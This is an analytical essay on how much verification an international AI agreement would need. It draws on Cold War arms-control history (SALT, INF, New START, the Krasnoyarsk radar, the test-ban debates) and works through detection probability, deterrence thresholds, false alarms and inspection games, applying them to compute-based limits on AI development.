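# How much verification an AI agreement needs: detection probability, deterrence and false alarms

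## What a verification standard has to settle

Verification means judging whether a party to an agreement is complying with it. In arms control, the parties are states that seldom trust each other, and each may gain by cheating undetected. A verification standard is the test a state applies before signing to decide whether the checking would be good enough to make the agreement worth having.

States have set very different standards for verification. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that hidden violations would seriously threaten them. Harack, Trager and colleagues draw on both cases to examine what states would want from an AI agreement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the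 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which both sides would benefit from a bargain but each is tempted to break it. Two states may each prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither will hold back unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same. If AI turns out to matter a great deal to national power, each will want strong assurance that the other is complying.

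### Four steps from observation to response

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. A government then has to decide whether to declare a violation, and then how to respond. Usage varies. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on international arms control bodies, Ifft counts the political judgement as part of verification, while Harack and colleagues use the word to cover monitoring as well. Keeping these steps separate is useful because different people carry them out and each can fail on its own.

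The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other mainly by national technical means, such as satellites and radars, which a state can use without entering the other's territory. In the late 1980s they added detailed data exchanges and on-site inspections. Analysts compared the information with the treaty text, but often could not say definitively whether the other side had complied. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for the US Congress, treats deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation as more political than technical. Leaders have to weigh uncertain information and consider whether the activity endangers their own country. Their response can range from requesting an explanation to leaving the treaty.

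*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes a 1980s dispute that went through all four steps. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Monitoring had worked, and comparing the radar with the treaty text was fairly easy. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter in the two countries' private consultative commission in 1983 and reported its finding in 1984, soon after President Reagan had announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. The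 accusation helped the administration answer critics of that programme. The radar had so little military value that the United States did not need to respond with a countermeasure, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

Many American analysts of the period expected the United States to detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing, because it would lack either the weapons or the will to respond. If they were right, better satellites would not have solved the problem.

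### Why no standard can demand certainty

US Secretary of State George Shultz, testifying in 1988 in support of a treaty with unusually thorough inspections, said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." The most basic reason is that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that no hidden team or building exists anywhere on its territory. Ifft therefore advises international inspectors to be wary of certifying compliance, since they may have visited the wrong site, visited the right site in the wrong month, or never met the person who knew about a violation. He also recognizes that, if this reasoning were applied without limit, no compliance question could ever be settled.

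Counting helps when an agreement concerns something finite, such as advanced chips, because every chip that monitors account for is one fewer that could be doing forbidden work. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect monitoring system that covers 80 per cent of a state's computing hardware, so that any cheating has to fit into the other 20 per cent. They say that whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement is for. The 80 per cent figure also depends on an estimate of the state's total hardware, and secret chip production would make that estimate too low.

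Secrecy is another obstacle, because even honest states have secrets to protect. Inspectors who enter a military base to count missiles may also learn how to attack it. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. A refusal of access is therefore weak evidence of cheating. A state that wants more certainty about its rival must usually reveal more about itself.

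Public debate has sometimes ignored these limits. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mocks both enthusiasts who thought all was well because satellites could supposedly read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up and alarmists who invented evasion schemes that no monitoring could defeat. People who hold either view can avoid deciding how much undetected cheating they would tolerate.

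### The five choices

Any state that does take the trouble has to settle five things.

A verification standard has to settle how large a violation monitors must catch. Ifft distinguishes three kinds of violation: technical slips, such as a missed deadline or an incomplete declaration; breaches that matter only politically; and breaches that could upset a strategic balance. American practice has concentrated on the last kind, known as militarily significant violations, which are large enough to change the balance of power or threaten the other side's security. Podvig and Woolf point out that even with a system designed around large violations, both Washington and Moscow would probably have demanded an explanation for smaller ones they happened to find.

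Time to detection matters because discovering a violation is of little use once the violator has secured its advantage. In missile treaties, the aim was to detect a violation early enough to offset it, for instance by building up one's own forces. The right deadline depends on how quickly the violation produces an advantage and how quickly the other side can respond.

Detection probability is the chance that monitors find a violation of a stated size within a stated time. The figure means very little unless both are stated. If monitors have an independent 10 per cent chance each month of finding a certain hidden facility, their chance of finding it within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. They would probably catch a violation that needs a year to achieve its purpose, but miss one that needs only a month.

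The false-alarm rate is the chance that monitoring signals a violation when a party is complying. Ifft recalls that in Cold War arms control, people mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites, and governments felt pushed by the media to pronounce on a case before anyone had analysed the data. Given the same evidence, monitors who raise the alarm more readily will miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent parties, so reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

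Finally, a verification standard has to settle who judges doubtful cases. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side judged the other's compliance and could raise concerns in a joint commission. Inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation". Treaties with many members tend to leave the judgment to a council or board, which suits countries that lack their own satellites and analysts. Such a body may be more credible than any single accuser, but it can be slow and may lack some of the information that national intelligence services have.

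Well-known formulas settle only some of this. The usual American one is high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. It specifies the size of violation that must be detected and how soon, but only loosely the probability of detection, and US officials of the 1970s and 1980s disagreed over whether it was strict enough. It also leaves out false alarms. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that verification for AI should aim for warning that is both "early" (before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage) and "reliable" (very likely to come). This aim leaves out false alarms too, since a monitoring system that raised the alarm every week would meet it.

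### What an AI agreement might limit, and what monitors could see

No verified international limit on AI development is in force as of December 2026. There are voluntary promises in the United States, but they do not let one state check another. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October document from the White House and leading AI companies as a path toward self-regulation. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports a White House statement that developers will set minimum oversight standards by 31 January and hire an outside auditor.

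*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to found an intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). On 30 November, the British prime minister was still urging nations to agree on the basic principle that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

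Proposals for limits on AI mostly concern computing power. An agreement could cap the size of a training run (the long computation that produces a model), cap the number of advanced chips a state may hold, or ban undeclared data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of training and certain dangerous research. Proposals focus on computing power because chips are physical objects that can be counted, fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. A single manufacturer, TSMC, also makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

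What monitors could observe depends on how much the monitored state allows. Wasil and colleagues survey ten methods. Without the monitored state's cooperation, another state can study satellite and infrared images for buildings and waste heat, estimate power use, follow customs records and payments, and listen to whistleblowers. If the monitored state allows access, inspectors can count chips in data centres, visit the factories that make them, interview developers and read their training records. With changes to the hardware, chips could report their own location or flag a forbidden use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centres, since developers can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites. They also describe a scheme in which a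 data centre logs what its chips did, a verifier re-runs a sample of the logged work to check the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run.

### Which rules look verifiable

Harack and colleagues tested several families of agreement against deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms improve fast, so a given stock of chips yields more and more capability. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a future treaty may have to cover. The table gives their verdicts under these assumptions.

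| Example of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
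| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fifth row matters most here, because a limit on training is a rule about computation in data centres. A state cannot verify such a rule from outside, since satellites and spies do not give it steady access to the details of what a rival's chips are computing. The entry changes from "no" to "yes" if the parties cooperate and use cryptography. Hardware in the data centre produces a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The operator later brings the data itself to a neutral data centre, which the parties have built and secured together. The commitment proves that this is the original data, and software that both sides have reviewed checks it against the rules and releases only the verdict. Some recent chips already have security features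 that could support this. The alternative is new equipment on the network cables, which by the paper's estimate might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install, compared with several years for new functions inside the chips.

The "yes" assumes that governments want the system and will pay for it, so its pessimism does not extend to politics. Other experts do not all share the technical optimism. Those whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about verification hardware gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper from late November by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms that are unevenly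 developed and need further research and testing.

Harack and colleagues also do not say what share of violations their system would catch, how soon it would catch them, or how often it would accuse an innocent state. They leave the required level of certainty to negotiators, who will have to weigh it against money, delay and the exposure of secrets. They expect hardware-based checks to allow fine adjustment, because states can combine independent methods and scale each one up or down. Checks that rely on watching people are much harder to scale and may achieve much less certainty.

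## "Adequate" and "effective" verification in US arms control policy

Each time a president asked the Senate to approve a nuclear treaty with Moscow, officials had to say how much certainty was enough. In the 1970s they promised "adequate" verification, and under Reagan they began to promise "effective" verification. Congress had already considered both words in 1977, when it amended the law on arms control agreements. According to SIPRI's 1985 book, the House of Representatives suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought that word less ambiguous.

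### Adequate verification and the double bind

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on long-range missile launchers in 1972. The SALT II treaty followed in June 1979, but the Senate never ratified it. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) reports that by mid-1968 US officials were privately ready to accept limits without close inspection, although they kept asking for it until 1970. They therefore needed a standard that satellites and radars could meet.

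Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification of a treaty was considered "adequate" if US intelligence could detect any cheating that created a serious military risk or shifted the strategic balance, early enough for the United States to respond effectively. The "militarily significant violation" test comes from this definition.

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, explained the reasoning to senators in July 1979. He argued that a Soviet leader tempted to cheat faced a "double bind". Cheating too small to be noticed would bring no military gain and would hardly be worth the political risk, and the United States would discover any militarily significant cheating soon enough to act. The argument depends on the size of the existing arsenals. With thousands of warheads on each side, only a very big secret programme would make any difference, and it would be hard to hide.

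One senator objected to the word "adequately" and suggested to Brown that his wife would be suspicious if he called himself adequately faithful. Brown replied, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered." The alternative to SALT II was no treaty, which would have left the Soviet Union free to build as it liked and hide what it built.

In the same summer, Thomas Milburn, a psychologist, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral student in political science, wrote Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) for a mock Senate hearing organised by Ohio State University. They proposed that verification is adequate when it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". By this definition, the United States need not be sure of catching a violation, as long as Soviet planners think the risk of being caught is too great.

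Milburn and Watman supported their optimism with a calculation. A new missile has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and the United States had a fair to excellent chance of detecting each stage except research. Even if that chance were only 50 per cent at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This assumes the stages are independent, which may overstate the chance of detection, because a state that has learned to hide its tests may also have learned to hide its factories. A state that secretly builds more of an existing missile can also skip development and testing, which leaves two stages and, on the same assumptions, a 25 per cent chance of escaping detection.

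Officials described adequacy in levels of confidence, from high to very low. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability", the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, because it implied an unattainable absolute. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) found that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, most of its limits on the quality of weapons with high to moderate confidence, and some provisions with only low confidence. The White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), a statement issued the same month, cited these findings as proof that the treaty was adequately verifiable. But the committee had added a footnote warning that its ratings measured only the uncertainty of monitoring, not the military importance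 of whatever monitors might miss. The administration therefore had to judge for itself how much confidence each provision needed, since low confidence might be harmless if the provision was trivial and even high confidence might be too little if it was vital.

### The critics' case

Critics doubted that all violations would be one of the two sizes Brown described. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, warned that incremental violations could alter the military balance. The State Department had just conceded that some Soviet cheating under SALT II might go undetected, but maintained that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any cheating large enough to change the nuclear balance.

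One case that the Heritage Foundation examined partly supports the State Department's position. In 1973 US intelligence saw the Soviet Union building about 150 new silos at its missile fields, although the 1972 agreement banned new launchers. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 after reviewing its intelligence. Heritage thought it implausible that Moscow would risk installing 150 illegal missiles, because it could not hide a programme of that size. It still worried that the silos might one day serve another purpose.

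Perry, writing for a conference on arms control after SALT II, made a stronger argument about slow cheating. Monitors would struggle to identify and interpret a small, drawn-out violation, and an American president would struggle to respond because Congress would want clear evidence before paying for an expensive arms build-up. Perry also questioned what it means to find a violation "in time". New weapons take so long to introduce that a state caught with one largely developed and partly deployed might gain about as much as if nobody had noticed until it was fully deployed.

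Another objection concerned what satellites could not see. SALT limited launchers because reconnaissance could find silos and submarines but could not count the warheads inside a missile. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, another Heritage Foundation paper, complained that the United States still did not know whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads, fourteen or more. The SS-20, a mobile missile aimed mainly at Europe, was even harder to count. The United States used satellites to count its canisters and the garages that housed them, and estimates of spare missiles ran from one to five per launcher. Dewey imagined that the Soviet Union might have 800 SS-20 launchers rather than the 440 the United States estimated. If it agreed to halve its force, it could keep 400 while the West believed it had 220.

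Under the treaty that later abolished these missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers and 654 SS-20 missiles, according to Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The launcher total was higher than the American estimate of 440 but far below 800, and there were about 1.3 missiles per launcher. Dewey was right that the satellite count was uncertain, but the margin was much smaller than he feared. This is only a rough check, because the totals cover only what the Soviet Union declared and cannot exclude a hidden stock.

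Some of the conduct that angered critics was legal, and better satellites would not have settled disputes about what the agreements allowed. The Soviet Union replaced its SS-11 missile, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of roughly 100, in silos that it had enlarged only slightly. The United States had tried to rule this out in 1972 in a unilateral statement that the Soviet side never accepted. SALT II let each side encrypt the data its missiles radioed to the ground during tests, except where doing so impeded verification. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the 1985 book, attributes one of the most serious disputes of the period to this poorly defined exception.

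### What changed under Reagan

Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, announced two principles. The administration would decide which limits mattered strategically and then devise ways to verify them, rather than confine itself to limits that satellites could check. It would also look for provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely and gave timely warning of real threats. Dewey considered "effective" a stricter test than "adequate" and took it to mean, in practice, an emphasis on on-site inspection.

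The best-known definition came from Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, during Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hafemeister records Nitze's wording, which can be compared with Brown's 1979 argument.

| Element | Brown on "adequate" verification | Nitze on "effective" verification |
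|---|---|---|
| Violation to detect | Cheating serious enough to affect the military balance | Any militarily significant move beyond the treaty's limits |
| Deadline | In time for whatever action the situation requires | In time to respond effectively |
| Aim of the response | Left open | To deny the violator the benefit |
| Smaller cheating | May go unseen, but is hardly worth the political risk | No mention |
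| Probability of detection | No figure | No figure |
| On-site inspection | No requirement | No requirement |

The "adequate" and "effective" standards are nearly the same. Nitze's demand that the response cancel the violator's gain is a useful addition, because a government can respond promptly and still be worse off than before. But the official formula of the 1970s already required an effective response, and Nitze only spelled out what that response would have to achieve. His definition does not require on-site inspection in the Soviet Union.

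Until 1992, "effective" verification differed from "adequate" verification mainly in how much access the United States demanded and how small an advantage officials would call significant. That year, Secretary of State James Baker changed the wording itself. Presenting the START treaty on long-range weapons to the Senate, he repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This addition answered the critics' point about incremental cheating and was stricter than anything Brown had promised.

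### What the INF inspectors found

The INF Treaty gave American inspectors access that no SALT negotiator had obtained. They watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles, inspected declared sites and kept a permanent post outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray missiles leaving the plant. Dewey reports that the United States had also sought short-notice inspections at all relevant facilities, but on 24 August 1987 it settled for a handful of declared ones. The treaty's total ban partly made up for the narrower inspections, because a single missile in the wrong place was a violation. Monitors checking a numerical limit who see one missile still have to know how many others exist.

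By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles, able to carry 3,154 warheads, along with 825 launchers. An official US report of March 1993 listed six kinds of violation. In one, Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty required them to travel separately. In another, two missiles were at a base that should no longer have had them. The Soviet side also refused for ten days in March 1990 to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. It objected to the American procedures, which the two sides then changed. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed most of them to sloppiness. He also criticised the report for devoting four pages to violations and a fifth of a page to compliance.

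The most serious case involved 72 SS-23 missiles that Moscow had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect, without declaring them. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s. The 72 missiles equalled nearly a third of the 239 SS-23s that the Soviet Union destroyed. Inspectors had no right to look for them because none of the three countries belonged to the treaty. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith and found a probable violation. Hafemeister judges Moscow less harshly because American negotiators had avoided asking about such arrangements, partly to protect a similar one with West Germany. The case is awkward for a verification standard because the inspections worked well at the sites they covered but missed a whole group of banned missiles elsewhere.

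### Krass on how much is enough

Allan Krass wrote his SIPRI book, subtitled *How Much Is Enough?*, before the INF Treaty existed. To explain the American dispute, he borrows a division of opinion into three schools. Members of the "substantive" school, such as Brown, care about violations that affect the military balance. "Legalists" care about every violation, because a state that breaks small promises may be testing whether anyone will enforce the large ones. Members of the "metaphysical" school start from suspicion, and their favourite saying was, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass points out that this is true by definition and so proves nothing. This reasoning requires the other side to prove that it has not cheated, which no state can do.

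Krass placed the Reagan administration somewhere between the legalists and the metaphysicians, and attributed the differences among them to military doctrine. People who think nuclear weapons serve only to deter a nuclear attack can tolerate a large shift in numbers, as long as their country could still retaliate, while people who think a modest lead lets a state coerce others worry about much smaller shifts. Both groups can sincerely promise to catch every militarily significant violation, but they will disagree widely about which violations are significant.

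An example from the book shows how hard it is to defend any particular threshold. Under a proposed ban on making nuclear explosive material, verification would count as adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production above 10 per cent of the US stockpile over ten years. Although that is only 1 per cent a year, Krass estimated that it would be enough material for at least 1,000 weapons annually. Secretly turning the material into usable weapons would be much harder than making it, but Brown thought the main problem was political, because a president who called such a system adequate would probably find that number on the front page of the New York Times.

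In the SIPRI book's *Conclusion*, Krass nevertheless sides with Brown, arguing that no other standard can keep a verification system working. If monitors treat every discrepancy as equally serious, they will raise so many suspicions that the treaty loses the confidence it was supposed to build. This is a good argument against pure legalism, but a much weaker one against someone who accepts the standard and wants a lower threshold. Krass acknowledges this when he says that the argument belongs in the debate over doctrine.

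He also thought governments had vastly overrated on-site inspection, since no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. He saw more promise in routine monitoring of declared facilities. The INF inspections, which began three years after his book appeared, consisted mostly of such monitoring.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar as a test

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best test of these standards, because the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. The dispute began in 1983, after an American satellite photographed the site during a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* describes a transmitter building almost 500 feet long and 300 feet wide. It stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory.

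Dewey says that a building of this size went unnoticed for about 18 months because US intelligence did not know to look there. Satellites concentrated on known test sites and other important places, and this building was remote. That counts against the more confident claims about satellites in the 1970s, since Brown assumed that large projects would be seen early.

The system still met the standard, however. A radar takes years to build and is of little use for a nationwide missile defence without interceptors, so 18 months of ignorance did the United States very little harm. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation with no militarily significant capacity to help shoot down American missiles. Few people on either side of the argument doubted that it was a violation. In Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, even an official of the Arms Control Association, a private group that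 generally defended the treaties, said it was a real issue. The Soviet Union kept to its space-tracking explanation until October 1989, six years into the dispute, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, acknowledged the breach.

The Krasnoyarsk radar fits badly with the double bind. Brown had divided cheating into violations too small to matter and violations too large to hide. The radar was too large to hide but did not matter much, and the Soviet Union built it anyway. Dewey concluded that the risk of detection did not deter Moscow. It seems fairer to conclude only that the risk did not deter a violation Moscow thought it could explain away. Krass had similarly argued that verification deters secret violations of military importance but does little to stop states from stretching ambiguous provisions. To a legalist, the radar showed bad faith regardless of its military value, and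 six years of evasive answers made that view easy to hold.

### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its supporters judged the treaty by the familiar test. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the purpose of verification as confidence that each side would learn of any militarily significant violation before it endangered security. A former Senate Intelligence Committee staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), recalled expecting New START to be effectively verifiable, chiefly because negotiators had designed the INF and START treaties to be verifiable and matched their main limits to what the United States could monitor.

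A State Department report obtained by The Washington Times (2010) went further, arguing that Russian cheating would have little if any effect on America's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that the United States could respond to a breakout by loading many more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. This follows Brown's reasoning and specifies what the response would be. It also makes the standard very lenient, because almost any verification system would pass if hardly any violation could be militarily significant, and it is then difficult to say what purpose inspections serve.

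New START's limits applied to the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot count. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. Both governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would respect the numerical limits, and the United States stopped sharing its data in return. The limits stayed in force for three more years without the treaty's main means of checking them.

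New START expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension it allowed. Its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites, or hiding weapons from them, lapsed the same day. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made a similar point about SALT II in 1979, noting that without the treaty the Soviet Union would be free to conceal far more.

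## How likely detection must be to deter cheating

Under Milburn and Watman's test, verification is adequate if the chance of discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. The test doesn't specify how high that is, which depends on what a state expects to gain and lose by cheating.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a state can either comply with an agreement or cheat once. Let C be what complying is worth to it, T what it gets from cheating undetected, and P what it gets if monitors catch it. If the detection probability is d, cheating is worth on average

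(1 − d) × T + d × P

Cheating does not pay if this average is no higher than C. Solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

If C = 10, T = 20 and P = −20, the state gains 10 (T − C) by cheating undetected, and getting caught leaves it 40 (T − P) worse off than escaping detection. A detection probability of 10/40, or 25 per cent, therefore removes the incentive to cheat, so monitoring could deter this state even if it missed three violations in four.

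A weaker penalty quickly raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating. The table keeps C at 10 and T at 20 and changes only what happens to a state caught cheating.

| Fate of a state that monitors catch | P | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Very heavy penalty | −80 | 10% |
| Penalty in the example above | −20 | 25% |
| Loses the whole benefit of the agreement, but nothing more | 0 | 50% |
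| Loses half the benefit of the agreement | 5 | 67% |
| Ends up no worse off than if it had complied | 10 | 100% |

If a state does better by cheating and getting caught (P) than by complying (C), even certain detection will not deter it.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from getting caught (C − P) to the gain from success (T − C), so the units do not matter. In the example the loss is three times the gain, so the threshold is one in four. If they were equal, it would be one in two. The calculation assumes that the state knows the odds and judges a gamble by its average result. It also assumes that monitors never accuse a complying state. False alarms would raise the threshold by making compliance less attractive.

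### Figures from the test-ban debate

Officials and scientists argued for decades about how likely detection had to be while their governments tried to ban nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT), according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. American scientists then calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge cavity would send out a signal at least 100 times weaker, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. A test hidden this way would be much less likely to be detected than the experts had estimated.

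One of the two ways to defend a treaty that might miss some tests was to argue that the honest side could tolerate some cheating. Seymour Melman, who led an early study of inspection for disarmament, thought that relaxing the arms race would add so much to security that some successful evasion was a risk well worth taking. This argument would hold even if detection deterred nobody.

Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, relied more on deterrence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963) records his testimony that verification had to provide "an adequate deterrent" but could never be foolproof. He also said that any violation that might escape detection had to be too small to affect the military balance substantially, and that the United States had to remain ready to resume testing. Harold Brown made a very similar argument for SALT II sixteen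 years later. Rusk gave no percentage and denied that any particular number of inspections was the key.

The seismologists Sykes and Evernden (1982) thought the United States could probably manage with much less than 90 per cent confidence of detecting any violation, the level people often assumed it would need. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, they wrote that a government planning even one secret test would want the chance of detection to be below 30 per cent, and perhaps far below. Their main reason was that the test-ban treaties under discussion all had an escape clause, so a state that badly needed to test could leave openly and would probably prefer that to the risk of exposure.

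The escape clause changes the calculation above, because cheating must now be worth more than leaving as well as complying. Suppose that leaving is worth 14 to a state for which complying is worth only 10. With T and P as before, the threshold falls from 25 per cent to (20 − 14)/40, or 15 per cent. The state will no longer comply, but it will leave openly, so others can respond.

The Soviet Union did something similar in August 1961. After almost three years without a nuclear test, it announced that it would resume testing the next day, then carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. This only weakly supports Sykes and Evernden, since no treaty bound the Soviet Union at the time and it could not have hidden atmospheric tests on that scale.

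In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 book, Krass writes that a government focused on detecting violations may demand a 90 per cent chance of detection, while one focused on deterring them may accept 30 per cent. He saw no objective way to choose, because the answer depends on how hostile the parties are and on what would follow a successful or unsuccessful violation. Under the formula, if 30 per cent is just enough to deter, a violator must lose a little over twice as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping detection. If deterrence requires 90 per cent, the loss must be only a ninth of the gain, so anyone who demands 90 per cent for deterrence is assuming that violators will hardly suffer.

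Sykes and Evernden also pointed out that developing a new weapon generally takes a series of tests, so the chance of catching at least one rises sharply. If each test independently had a 30 per cent chance of being detected, that chance would be 66 per cent over three tests and 83 per cent over five. They proposed a network of 30 seismic stations, half of them inside the Soviet Union. By their estimate, it would have a 70 per cent chance of detecting a muffled half-kiloton explosion anywhere outside a salt dome, which is much better than their argument required.

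In the SALT debate, the argument from deterrence usually came without percentages, apart from Milburn and Watman's illustrative 50 per cent.

### Inspectors with too few inspections

So far the detection probability has been a fixed number. In practice it often depends on where and when inspectors look, and the other side can plan around them. This problem was acute in the test-ban negotiations. In 1960 the United States proposed rules that would have allowed about 20 on-site inspections a year. By 1963 it had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three. There would have been more suspicious tremors than inspections, and the Soviet Union would have known how many inspections the Americans had left.

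An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who can make only a limited number of inspections and a party that may cheat. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a series of events, such as tremors under a test ban or items on an assembly line.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The other side can violate the agreement once, in either period, and it sees whether the inspector has already used the inspection. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the other side complies throughout. The other side's score is the negative of the inspector's.

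| | Other side complies in period 1 | Other side violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspects in period 1** | −1 | +1 |
| **Waits** | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the inspector has no inspection left for the second period, so the other side can violate safely. The entry below it is 0 because an inspector who has waited can be sure of catching a violation in the second period, so the other side does not attempt one.

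Each side does worse if the other can predict its moves. Suppose the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the other side complies at first, the inspector's average score is −p. If it violates at once, the average is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector does best by making these equal, so that the other side gains nothing from timing its violation. Setting −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3, and the inspector's average score is −1/3.

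The inspector should not simply toss a coin to decide when to inspect, because an inspection held in reserve protects the second period completely, while one used early leaves that period unprotected. If the inspector inspected in the first period half the time, the other side would always comply in that period and then violate in the second whenever the inspection had already been used. The inspector's average payoff would drop to −1/2.

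Deterrence fails here because the other side can watch before deciding when to cheat. With these scores, C is 0, T is 1 and P is −1, so the threshold is 50 per cent. If the other side had to fix the date of its violation in advance, a coin toss would give it a 50 per cent chance of getting caught in either period, and it would gain nothing on average by cheating. Because it can wait, it gains 1/3 on average, and when both sides play their best strategies it gets away with a violation in four games out of nine.

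*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a solution for any number of periods and inspections. With ten periods and the same scores, its formula gives the inspector an average score of −0.82 with one inspection, −0.48 with three and −0.20 with five. Even being able to inspect half the periods does not quite remove the incentive to cheat.

### Announcing the odds

Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, changed two of Dresher's assumptions in the 1960s. In Dresher's game, the inspector does best when it catches a violator. Maschler assumed that the inspector would rather see compliance, since even a violation it catches means that the inspection system has failed. He also let the inspector commit to a strategy and announce it beforehand, giving the probability of an inspection in each period but not the dates.

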